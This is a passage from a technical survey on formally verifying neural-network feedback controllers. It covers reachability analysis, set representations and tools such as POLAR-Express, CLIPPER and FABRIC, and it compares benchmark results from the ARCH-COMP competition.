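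Boxes also lose the links between state variables. Suppose two state variables each lie between −1 and 1, and the plant rotates this square of possible states by 45 degrees per step. The square keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If the verifier replaces the set with such a box at every step, its enclosure is 32 times too wide after ten steps. This effect, called wrapping, can occur even without a controller. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, suspect that wrapping is why their box-based tool does worse than CORA on vehicles that turn.

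The network and the plant both add to the overestimate of the reachable states. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) calls this dual overestimation and describes the network's share as extremely unpredictable. The two shares also increase each other, because a wider set of states leaves more neurons that might be active or inactive, which makes the network harder to bound and widens the next set. Verification tools limit the overestimate by tracking how variables depend on each other, which takes more computation.

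### The price of splitting

A verifier can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces and follow each one separately. In the example above, every piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step but starts smaller. With 58 equal pieces, the computed intervals stay between −1 and 1 for all ten steps.

Fifty-eight runs take little computation for one variable, but the number of pieces multiplies with each added variable. Halving each side of a box gives two pieces in one dimension, 64 for the cruise controller's six state variables, and 2¹² = 4,096 for a quadrotor's twelve. Halving every side again raises the quadrotor's total to almost 17 million. If each of the twelve variables needed 58 pieces, the total would be about 10²¹.

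A verifier can save work by splitting only the variables that matter most, as CROWN-Reach presumably did when it proved the quadrotor benchmark with 1,024 pieces. But no method of choosing pieces can avoid exponential growth in every case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that for ReLU networks, simple enumeration has essentially the best possible dependence on the number of inputs. It suggests getting around this with networks that have few linear regions, training methods that guarantee easy verification, or special architectures.

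Splitting, like wrapping, does not come from learning. The Aalborg group's grid for its cruise game grows in the same way, though it divides the states of the two cars and contains no neural network.

### Why training gives no worst-case guarantee

Reinforcement learning maximises an average, so a state influences the weights roughly in proportion to how often the policy visits it. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million control periods, a training run of a million periods has a 37 percent chance of never including it, and one or two occurrences hardly affect the network. Improving the policy can make this worse, because emergencies become rarer and training includes fewer examples of recovering from them. Engineers can start simulated runs in dangerous states, but only in those they think of.

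Testing on more data does not verify the loop either. Learning theory usually bounds the expected difference between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Ivanov and colleagues note that tight bounds of this kind are hard to obtain for deep networks, and even a tight bound would limit only the average difference.

Penalties only discourage violations. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of a player who must keep a ball bouncing and decides every tenth of a second whether to hit it. Each hit loses 1 point and works only when the ball is at least four metres up. Letting the ball come to rest loses 1,000 points. The learned strategy is near-optimal, with about 48 hits in two minutes, but it is not safe. As with the policy that tailgates for extra reward, the scoring helps explain why: skipping a hit raises the expected score whenever it adds less than a one-in-a-thousand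 chance of the ball coming to rest. A larger penalty reduces the acceptable risk, but never to zero. It can also make the policy perform worse, leaving the controller neither safe nor optimal.

Poor training in rare states also makes verification harder. An over-approximation can include unreachable states unlike anything in the network's training data. The network may output extreme commands in those states, and the verifier must include them, which widens the enclosure further. A loop can therefore be safe in every real run and still be hard to prove safe because of how the network behaves in states that never occur.

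A proof about a network holds only for the weights that the verifier checked, so it may not hold after retraining. Tian and colleagues observed that verification results can vary greatly between networks for the same system, even when only the weights differ. An updated policy may earn more reward and still fail the check that the old one passed. Parts of some proofs can be reused after an update. Schwan and colleagues' stability proof for their converter covers any network that stays within 0.1 of the original predictive controller, so after retraining they would only have to search for the largest error again.

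### The same plant with a hand-written controller

Suppose an engineer controls the car in the ARCH-COMP benchmark with a linear rule that sets the acceleration from the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. The verifier can substitute this rule into the plant's equations, just as we substituted u = −0.5x, which preserves the link between state and input. Finding the strongest command over a box of states takes one linear program instead of up to 10³⁰. The engineer also knows why the rule should work and can use that reasoning in the proof. The verifier must still deal with air drag, wrapping and the extra computation from splitting.

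Hand-written controllers can be hard to verify too. A long list of if-then rules creates many combinations of cases, much as ReLU neurons do. Schilling and Zimmermann point out that safety is also undecidable for loops whose controller is a decision tree that only compares variables with constants. If the plant is complex enough, safety is undecidable even without a controller.

An experiment by Tian and colleagues helps separate the effect of learning from the effect of the network's form. They divided the state space into boxes and used reinforcement learning to choose one linear rule for each box. A verifier can analyse such a controller without approximating it. On the same control tasks, these controllers earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks and were up to 438 times faster to verify. In one example with two state variables and four boxes, the four learned rules were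 nearly identical.

So a trained controller can still be easy to check. The layered network makes verification harder. The training objective provides no worst-case guarantee, so the box-by-box controllers also lack one until someone verifies them. A drawback of these controllers is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### How often the worst case arises

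The networks in the hardness proofs look very different from a typical controller. The network that Bournez and colleagues construct reads its stored digits by multiplying a state variable by 4 each time it moves along the simulated computer's memory. After fifty moves, a difference in the thirtieth decimal place grows to about 1. A well-designed control loop instead brings nearby states closer together. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks which never enlarge differences fall outside the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but they have not proved it. They also say that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

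Many learned controllers are also small, and over a narrow set of states most of their neurons may stay either active or inactive. Sälzer and Lange's polynomial-time result suggests that such cases should be manageable. Akinwande and colleagues' tool certified a discrete-time version of the cruise controller in half a second, which is consistent with this.

This is a good reason not to assume that NP-completeness makes practical controllers impossible to verify, but it gives no assurance that the next one can be verified. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle, because current tools cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems. None of the six tools they compared could certify the discrete-time version of the twelve-variable quadrotor, although one of them, CORA, verified the continuous-time version in the 2026 competition.

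## Computing every state the loop can reach

Reachability analysis computes the over-approximation of the reachable states that a bounded-time proof uses. The result can be useless if the tool analyses the controller and plant separately, as in the earlier example with u = −0.5x. Much of the progress since 2019 has come from better ways of analysing them together.

### One control period at a time

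Most tools use the same procedure, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out as an algorithm. It takes the current set of states X_k, which is at first the initial set, through one control period:

1. Bound the network. Compute a set U_k that contains every command the network can give for a state in X_k.
2. Propagate the plant. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the period if it starts in X_k and holds a command from U_k. Engineers call this set a flowpipe.
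3. Check the property. If part of the flowpipe lies outside the allowed states, the tool has to refine its computation or answer "unknown".
4. Take the states at the end of the flowpipe as X_{k+1} and repeat.

The flowpipe covers the time between readings because a plant can leave the allowed states and return before the controller next looks.

A small loop is enough to compare the methods. Its network computes u = −ReLU(x), its plant follows x_next = x + 0.5u, and x starts anywhere from −1 to 2. A negative x gives u = 0 and stays where it is, while a positive x is halved, so the true set of states after one step is [−1, 1].

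With plain intervals, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], so u lies in [−2, 0] and x_next in [−2, 2]. The lower bound on x_next combines x = −1 with the command u = −2, which the network gives only at x = 2. A second step widens the interval to [−3, 2], although the true set has shrunk to [−1, 0.5].

Linear bounds avoid this. Between −1 and 2, the graph of ReLU lies below the line (2/3)(x + 1), which joins its two ends, and above the line x. Since x_next = x − 0.5 ReLU(x), the upper line gives the lower bound on the next state:

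x_next ≥ x − (1/3)(x + 1) = (2/3)x − 1/3 ≥ −1

The lower line gives the upper bound:

x_next ≤ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≤ 1

The result, [−1, 1], is exact because x stays in the formula until the last step, so the position and the command always belong to the same state.

The upper bound on x_next also depends on which line bounds ReLU from below. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is valid and gives x_next ≤ 2 − α, so the zero line gives only x_next ≤ 2. α-CROWN, which Akinwande and colleagues use as a starting point, searches for the best slopes by gradient descent or ascent. Because every slope in this range gives a sound bound, a poor search can make the result less precise but cannot produce a false proof.

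### What each kind of set keeps

A tool needs some way to store the sets it computes, and its choice determines which links between variables survive.

A zonotope represents each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1, so variables that contain the same symbol stay linked. The starting set in the example becomes x = 0.5 + 1.5e₁. For a ReLU, the usual construction bounds the graph between two parallel lines, here (2/3)x and (2/3)(x + 1), and adds a new symbol for the position between them. This gives [−1, 1.33] for the next state.

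A star set adds linear constraints on the symbols. A tool can then introduce a variable y for ReLU(x) and require y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) together, so it doesn't have to choose between the two lower bounds. The result is exact in this example, but finding the range of a variable requires solving a linear program.

Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of the symbols, so they can describe curved sets. A Taylor model also uses a polynomial p, together with a remainder interval I, and the true value always lies in p + I. In a control loop, the variables of p are the starting state and time. Wang and colleagues distinguish tools mainly by whether they compute a functional over-approximation, which describes how the present state depends on the starting state, or a range over-approximation, which describes only where the present state can be.

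The tool POLAR-Express approximates each ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial, which is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points. On [−1, 2], the degree-2 polynomial is s + s², where s = (x + 1)/3. It is never below ReLU on this interval, and the largest gap between them is 4/9, at x = 0. ReLU(x) therefore lies between that polynomial minus 4/9 and the polynomial itself, which gives [−1, 1.22] for the next state.

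| Representation | What it keeps | What it loses | Next state in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | The range of each variable | All links between variables | [−2, 2] |
| Zonotope | Linear links | Curved links and extra constraints | [−1, 1.33] |
| Star set | Linear links and linear constraints | Curved links | [−1, 1] |
| Polynomial zonotope | Curved links through shared symbols | Whatever the polynomial does not fit | [−1, 1.22] with the quadratic above |
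| Taylor model | Polynomial dependence on the starting state | Links within the remainder | [−1, 1.22] with the quadratic above |

The more elaborate polynomial does worse here than two straight lines because a smooth curve fits the kink of a ReLU badly. It does better on the plant, where a car's motion involves smooth terms such as v cos θ, and over many periods of feedback.

Taylor models still accumulate some wrapping error, because ordinary interval arithmetic puts the remainder into a new box at every operation. POLAR-Express stores the matrices that should act on the remainders and multiplies them together, so it needs a box only at the end of the network. This makes the amount of computation grow quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly.

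### From Verisig to POLAR-Express

The first tools adapted methods from older fields. Verisig, by Ivanov and colleagues, turned the network into a hybrid system so that an existing tool for such systems could analyse the network and plant together. If a quantity g starts at 1/2 and follows g' = x · g · (1 − g), then after one unit of time it equals the sigmoid of x. Each layer can therefore become a mode in which the neurons' values evolve for one unit of artificial time before a jump passes them to the next layer. This method requires an activation function that solves a suitable differential equation, which rules out ReLU.

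Other early methods sampled the network's inputs, fitted one polynomial to the whole network and bounded the error. Wang and colleagues note that these methods cannot handle more than a few dimensions because they need too many samples.

NNV, a verification tool for neural networks, passes star sets through the layers. When a ReLU may be active or inactive, NNV can split the star in two. In the example, the pieces [−1, 0] and [0, 2] lead to exactly [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. Each such split can double the number of stars, so NNV can instead keep a single star with the three constraints on y.

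In 2019 Tran and colleagues used this method on an emergency braking system whose policy came from reinforcement learning. They searched step by step and mapped the whole region of starting conditions from which they could guarantee safety. An earlier method based on general polyhedra could not prove the system safe. The network's input was small because the controller read distance and speed as numbers.

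POLAR-Express followed in 2023. Wang and colleagues compared it with six alternatives on 12 plants and 30 networks, and it proved or disproved the property for all 30. They built one of the alternatives by combining two strong tools. The network verifier α,β-CROWN computed the range of commands, and Flow\* used Taylor models to propagate the plant's state. The combination proved none of the properties and disproved just two, because only a range passed from one tool to the other.

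Verification tools differ widely on a cruise controller with three layers of 20 tanh neurons. POLAR-Express proved it safe in under 3 seconds, CORA in 3.7 seconds and RINO in 10 seconds. Verisig 2.0, which already used Taylor models, took 33 minutes. NNV, JuliaReach and the α,β-CROWN combination all returned "unknown".

POLAR-Express handled a quadrotor with twelve state variables in about nine minutes, and every other tool tested failed. Verisig 2.0 ran for five hours and failed within the first control period. JuliaReach's set grew too large to be useful after 25 periods. CORA's set did not contain the simulated runs, so that version was unsound on this example. A later version of CORA proved the quadrotor benchmark in 2026. Wang and colleagues tuned all the tools themselves, which may favour POLAR-Express, but tuning does not explain crashes or sets that miss simulated runs.

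### Joining linear bounds to the plant

The standard technique for verifying a network by itself, without a plant, is CROWN, which computes linear bounds on the output of the whole network. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, as in the example above. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly, so CROWN can handle much larger networks than methods that carry polynomials through every neuron.

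CROWN-Reach combines such bounds on the network with Flow\*'s Taylor models of the plant. One way to turn two lines into a Taylor model is to use the line midway between them as the polynomial and half their largest gap as the remainder. The lines x and (2/3)(x + 1) then become (5/6)x + 1/3 with a remainder of ±0.5, and the next state lies in [−1, 1.25]. This keeps the link between x and u, unlike the combination that Wang and colleagues tested, but the interval is wider than the exact result, [−1, 1]. The two lines meet at x = 2, but the remainder has the same width for every x.

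When the bounds are too loose, a tool can use branch and bound. It splits the problem into pieces, bounds each piece, sets aside the ones it has proved and splits the rest again. It can split the box of inputs or split a neuron into an active and an inactive case. The pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can bound many at once.

### One graph for the whole loop

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, applies linear bounds and branch and bound to the plant as well. For each nonlinear function in the plant's equations, such as v cos θ, it computes upper and lower bounds at the points of a grid. It then places one plane below all the lower bounds and another above all the upper ones. The software that propagates the bounds can then treat this part of the plant as an activation function with several inputs. CLIPPER connects one copy of the network and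 plant per control period, so fifty periods of driving become a single large graph.

CLIPPER first quickly computes a box that encloses the states after each period. If the check fails at some period, CLIPPER bounds the states there again with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves information about how states at different times depend on each other. If these bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into pieces. Unlike an ordinary network verifier, it can split the state at an intermediate time, such as the car's heading after 15 periods, and then recompute the later boxes for each piece.

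Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on twelve test cases from the 2025 ARCH-COMP suite. They turned every plant into a discrete-time system with Euler's method, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate throughout each period. Four of the twelve specifications do not hold in this version. For the other eight, the tools took the following times in seconds:

| Test case | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
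|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | fails | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA (a cart with a rotating actuator) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | fails | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle car model | 79.1 | 13.3 | fails | fails | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | fails | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard network | 865 | 265 | fails | fails | unsupported | unsupported |
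| Navigation, robust network | 106 | 7.4 | fails | fails | unsupported | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | fails | fails | fails | fails | unsupported | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | fails | fails | fails | fails | unsupported | unsupported |

The paper counts ten cases as solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA, but those totals include cases where the specification is false and the tool only computed a set. CLIPPER proved the specification in six cases and CORA in five. CLIPPER's clearest gain is over OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which encode the loop as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. It is 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than they are on the cases they support. CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and the navigation robot. It also produced the smallest final set in six of the twelve cases, while CLIPPER did so in two.

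The comparison looks careful. Akinwande and colleagues checked their settings against each tool's competition scripts and corrected CORA's when they found a difference. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so they had to change its source code. They also had to run CORA at reduced precision on the cruise controller because the usual setting crashed.

Two smaller experiments help explain CLIPPER's speed. On the unicycle, breaking each plant function into its elementary parts gave a set 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long. Splitting states at intermediate times, instead of splitting only the starting set, made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces but took 15 to 25 percent longer.

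CLIPPER can also split neurons, but it never did so in these tests because its branching rule always estimated a larger gain from splitting the states. In the first pass over the unicycle, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were undecided, meaning they could be either active or inactive. The exponential number of neuron combinations in the hardness proofs therefore hardly arose, and most of the error that mattered came from the plant. The experiments provide little evidence of how well neuron splitting would work on a network with many undecided neurons.

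Because the proofs use Euler's method, they apply only to an approximation of the plant, and only at the instants when the controller reads the state. For the cruise controller, the approximation makes little difference. In one period, the car's acceleration closes 20 percent of its gap to the commanded value, instead of 18 percent. For the pendulum, the approximation may determine whether the property holds. Sampling found violations in the discrete version, although three tools verified the continuous version in the 2026 competition.

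The printed description of the TORA case is also inconsistent with its result. The paper gives the control period as 1 second. With that step, Euler's method multiplies the distance of the cart's state (position and velocity) from zero by √2 each period, while the actuator can reduce it by at most 0.1. The cart would leave its permitted range by the fifth period whatever the network did, yet five tools certify that it stays in range for all twenty. A misprinted step length is a more likely explanation than five unsound tools.

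### Working backward from the goal

If a forward analysis stays precise for 47 control periods but becomes too loose just before the fiftieth, a tool can cover the last three periods by working backward from the goal to compute which states lead there. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) combines forward and backward analysis.

The backward part needs different approximations for different properties. To prove that every run reaches the goal, the tool needs an under-approximation of the states that are certain to lead there. This set may omit some of those states but must not include any others. If the forward set after 47 periods fits inside it, all runs reach the goal. To prove that no run becomes unsafe, the tool needs an over-approximation of the states that might lead to the unsafe region. The same forward set must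 lie outside this over-approximation, and the earlier forward sets must avoid the unsafe region itself.

Working backward through a network is awkward because many states can produce the same command. A ReLU, for example, returns zero for every negative input. FABRIC describes the plant and network with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables, then uses an optimisation program to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among states that can reach the target in one period. The constraints are loose at first because they have to hold over the whole operating range, but the resulting bounds form a smaller box. FABRIC repeats the calculation on that box with tighter constraints until it stops shrinking much. For a six-variable attitude-control model, the final box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume computed by the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP, and FABRIC took less time.

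To find an under-approximation, FABRIC samples states in this box, keeps those that provably move into the target, and fits a large box among them. It then checks the fitted box with an ordinary forward analysis, so bad samples can waste time but can't lead to a false proof. BURNS, the only earlier tool for this task, found no usable set for the unicycle or the attitude model. On the easier TORA, BURNS found larger sets than FABRIC did, but more slowly and without a final check.

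The experiments compare FABRIC with OvertPoly's forward analysis alone. For networks of medium size, the times in seconds were:

| Plant | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude control | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

A single forward run proves both properties, so a fair comparison uses the total time needed to prove them separately. Akinwande and colleagues report a speedup of up to seven times for the unicycle, but that is for one property at a time. Across all three network sizes, proving both properties separately is 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than the forward run for the unicycle, but takes about twice as long for attitude control and around eight times as long for TORA.

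Backward analysis therefore helps when the forward analysis becomes slow near the end and the backward steps are fast, but nobody yet knows how to predict when this will happen. The number of backward periods (three for the unicycle, five for TORA, two for attitude control) was chosen by hand. A faster forward tool may also remove the advantage. CLIPPER later verified a unicycle in 79 seconds, though with a different network and a graphics processor.

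### Verifying a smaller network instead

If the network is the slow part of the computation, an engineer can train a smaller network that behaves similarly and verify that one instead. This proof alone does not apply to the original, which may accelerate and cause a crash in a state where the smaller network brakes.

The proof also covers the large network if the engineer knows a bound ρ on the difference between the two networks' outputs at every state the analysis visits. The tool computes the set of the small network's commands, enlarges it by ρ in every direction and uses the enlarged set as the plant's input. This set contains the large network's command, which is never more than ρ away from the small one's. As in Schwan and colleagues' converter proof, ρ must bound the largest error, not the average.

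*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) computes ρ by joining the two networks into one that outputs their difference and bounding that output. Xiang and Shao applied the method to a cruise controller similar to the ARCH-COMP one, with a control period of 0.01 seconds and a horizon of three seconds. They replaced the original network, which had five layers of 20 neurons, with one that had two layers of 5, and ρ was 1.0234 m/s². The time to compute the reachable set fell from 12.4 seconds to 1.1, excluding the calculation of ρ, which requires analysing the large network once.

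However, the method as printed mistakenly enlarges the set of commands by ρ/2 instead of ρ. If the small network always outputs 0 and the large one always outputs 1, then ρ is 1, but enlarging the set {0} by one half gives [−0.5, 0.5], which does not contain 1. Xiang and Shao's published computation is therefore not sound, but enlarging the set by ρ fixes it.

The safety verdict for this car probably still holds. The missing 0.51 m/s² of acceleration, applied for the full three seconds, would use up about 3.5 metres of the spare distance, and the cars start about 30 metres farther apart than the rule requires. The larger enclosure would be less precise, so on a harder problem the corrected method might fail where the printed one appears to succeed.

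### Longer times and more starting states

All of these computations cover a finite time horizon. The longest above is 300 control periods, for Xiang and Shao's cruise controller. In a fast converter, 300 periods would last only 0.03 seconds. Running the tools for longer helps only while the enclosure of the reachable states stays tight.

A bounded computation can still cover all future time if the set of states reached after some period lies inside the initial set, by the same argument as for the sampled thermostat. In the small example, [−1, 1] lies inside [−1, 2], so a single step proves that x never leaves [−1, 2]. The interval method does not prove this, because its result, [−2, 2], is not inside [−1, 2]. The argument also fails for the cruise benchmark, where the cars' positions keep increasing and the lead car keeps braking, so the loop does not return to states like those it started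 from.

The second restriction is the initial set, which for the cruise controller spans only 0.2 m/s of speed for each car. Covering speeds from 20 to 40 m/s for both cars in pieces of that size would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 runs, or about an hour and a half at CLIPPER's half a second per run. Splitting each car's starting acceleration into ten ranges as well would raise the total to a million runs and almost six days. These figures are optimistic, because some of the new starting states will be unsafe or much harder to verify.

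In a second emergency-braking study, from 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak tried to cover every state of a car that approaches a stopped obstacle and judges the distance from a camera image. A generative network replaces the camera and produces each image from the distance and four small random numbers, redrawn every 0.05 seconds. The state has only two variables, a distance of up to 60 metres and a speed of up to 30 m/s. Cai and colleagues divided these states into 10,000 cells, simulated 5,000 runs from each to find unsafe cells, and tried to prove the rest safe by joining several control periods into one network. They could join at most three periods, and 3,868 cells remained undecided.

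Akinwande and colleagues then ran CLIPPER on those cells. They also used a physical argument that drag slows the car even if the network never brakes, so a cell is safe if drag alone stops the car in time. Together these methods settled 1,116 cells, and the experiments took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The other 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the state space, have not been proved safe or shown to be unsafe. Akinwande and colleagues expect that settling them will require splitting neurons, an option that CLIPPER's branching rule has not yet selected on any system.

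## What current tools can prove on the shared benchmarks

Run times from different tool papers are hard to compare, because each research group picks its own plants, settings and computers. Since 2019, tool developers have run a yearly comparison, ARCH-COMP, at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for neural network control systems uses common benchmarks, a common computer and public code.

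### How the competition works

Participants agree on the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join. Each team packs its tool into a Docker image, a file containing a program and everything it needs to run, and uploads it to a server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark, and some do not report results for every benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues call the competition "friendly" and say its goal is to survey existing solutions, not to rank them. They acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks involved compromises and may suit some tools better than others. Ladner (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, plans to extend the automated evaluation to all ARCH-COMP categories.

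Even on the same computer, the run times are only roughly comparable. CORA runs in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia, and the two languages differ in speed. CROWN-Reach and immrax can use a graphics processor, but the server's specification doesn't list one. The teams also use the CPU differently. For one TORA case, JuliaReach analysed 240 pieces of the starting set one after another, although it could have analysed them in parallel.

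A separate competition, VNN-COMP, tests tools that check networks in isolation. For a cruise controller, such a tool could check whether the network commands braking for every reading within given ranges. In ARCH-COMP, tools instead check whether the car keeps its distance through fifty decisions, each of which affects the next reading. VNN-COMP 2025 had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Some networks that tools can analyse in isolation are much larger than those in ARCH-COMP, which have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

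### The twelve benchmarks

The 2026 suite contains no DC-DC converter. Its twelve benchmarks are as follows, with some of the network sizes taken from Akinwande and colleagues:

| Benchmark | State variables | Controller | Decisions | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50 | Keep the safe distance |
| TORA | 4 | 3 layers of 100, or 3 of 20 (two versions) | 20 or 10 | Stay in a box, or reach a target |
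| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 50 | Reach a small box |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | Nine networks with 5 layers of 20 | 10 | Stay over 100 feet above or below another aircraft |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 25 | 20 | Keep the angle in a range after half a second |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Two networks | 20 | Keep angles and angular speeds within limits |
| Airplane | 12 | Layers of 100, 100 and 20 | 20 | Limit sideways drift and rotation |
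| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 30 | Avoid an unsafe box |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | Climb to an altitude and stay there |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 layers of 64 (two versions) | 30 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal |
| CartPole | 4 | One network | 500 | Balance a pole almost motionless, mid-track |

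VerticalCAS models a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Every second, one of nine networks, selected by the previous advisory, scores nine possible advisories. The pilot can respond to most advisories with one of several accelerations, and the property should hold for all of them. Because some tools cannot handle this choice efficiently, the rules allow the assumption that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. A "verified" result under either assumption does not cover every sequence of accelerations the pilot could choose. Even the second assumption can miss the worst case, because the acceleration that is worst for one second also changes the later advisories and may not be the worst over ten seconds.

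VerticalCAS has eight of the suite's 23 cases, one for each combination of four initial rates of descent and two assumptions about the pilot. Five of the eight are false, but four of those would be false whatever the networks advised, so we can't learn anything about the networks from them. In those four, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one and descends at 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. If it starts 129 feet above at the slower rate, it violates the requirement even if it immediately accelerates upward at a third of gravity, the most the benchmark allows. By the benchmark's equations, it is then only 99.5 feet above the other aircraft after two seconds.

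### The 2026 results

In the table below, a number alone is the time in seconds that a tool took to verify the property, and a dash means the team reported no result. The immrax results apply to a version of the loop in which the network acts continuously.

| Case | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.18 | 2.92 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| TORA, stay in box | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
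| TORA, reach (sigmoid) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| TORA, reach (tanh) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| VerticalCAS (8 cases) | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 2 verified, 2 falsified | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.65 | 4.1 | falsified |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified | falsified | falsified | – |
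| Airplane | falsified | falsified | falsified | – |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | contradictory |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard | 412 | 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| CartPole | 227, smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradict each other. This is some evidence that the tools' implementations are sound, because a false proof by one could have contradicted a violation found by another. Together they settle 21 of the 23 cases, if we accept the simplified pilots in VerticalCAS. Spacecraft docking and the full version of CartPole remain unsettled.

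In the double pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" controller fails and the "less robust" one passes, but their requirements differ. The "more robust" controller must keep every angle and angular speed between −1.5 and 1.5, and the "less robust" one between −1.7 and 2. Both start with values of up to 1.3, so the values have much less room to vary under the "more robust" controller.

For attitude control, immrax's results table lists "falsified", but according to the accompanying text, its developers verified the benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues list attitude control among the cases where continuous feedback can change the outcome, which is consistent with the table. However, the accompanying text describes a violating run only for the single pendulum, not for attitude control. In Akinwande and colleagues' discrete-time tests, immrax certified the property. The benchmark's description may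 have added to the confusion, because it specifies that the system should avoid the unsafe box and then gives the aim as showing that this specification does not hold. The published results do not settle which verdict is correct.

### Three hard cases

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, and its equations multiply speeds by sines and cosines of its angles. Six of the variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach splits each of the three position ranges into eight parts and one velocity range into two, which gives 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's proof is for ranges a hundredth as wide, so it covers only a trillionth of the starting set's volume. CORA's advantage probably comes from its polynomial zonotopes, since JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network and CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds. However, CORA fails on the "less robust" double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach solves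 with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72.

Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and a linear plant. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear specification. The spacecraft's speed must not exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. In the starting set, the nearest position is 99 metres from the target, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, and the highest speed is 0.396 m/s. The spacecraft can therefore start within 0.007 m/s of the limit, so a small overestimate is enough to make the proof fail. If it coasted toward the target from that state, it would break the limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls as it gets closer. The network has to brake in time.

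But the specification is only part of the problem. CORA's enclosure of the spacecraft's states grows out of control over the forty seconds, which would be a problem even with a simpler limit. JuliaReach succeeds if the starting range of each velocity component is halved. The highest starting speed is then 0.198 m/s, which is allowed at any distance.

CartPole is hard because its controller acts 500 times, once every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. The cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must be within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on, although the position and angle can start as far away as 0.1. The tool's enclosure of these states must therefore shrink by a factor of 100. Suppose that in each period the controller brings the states 2 percent closer to zero and the tool adds an error e to each side of its enclosure. The enclosure then settles at 50e on each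 side, because 2 percent of 50e is e. To meet the requirement, e must be at most 0.00002.

CORA proves CartPole only after cutting the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 percent of its width, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent, of the original volume. Counting the ticks for each tool is misleading because the results table marks this proof as verified, with an asterisk, but lists JuliaReach's proofs for smaller starting sets of the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft as "unknown".

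### What changed after 2024

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) recall in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that three tools attempted five benchmarks in the first competition, in 2019, and verified fewer than two each on average. By 2024 there were five tools and twelve benchmarks, including the new navigation and CartPole problems. Progress has been slower since then. The 2025 and 2026 competitions reused all twelve benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the four tools that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts as the year before.

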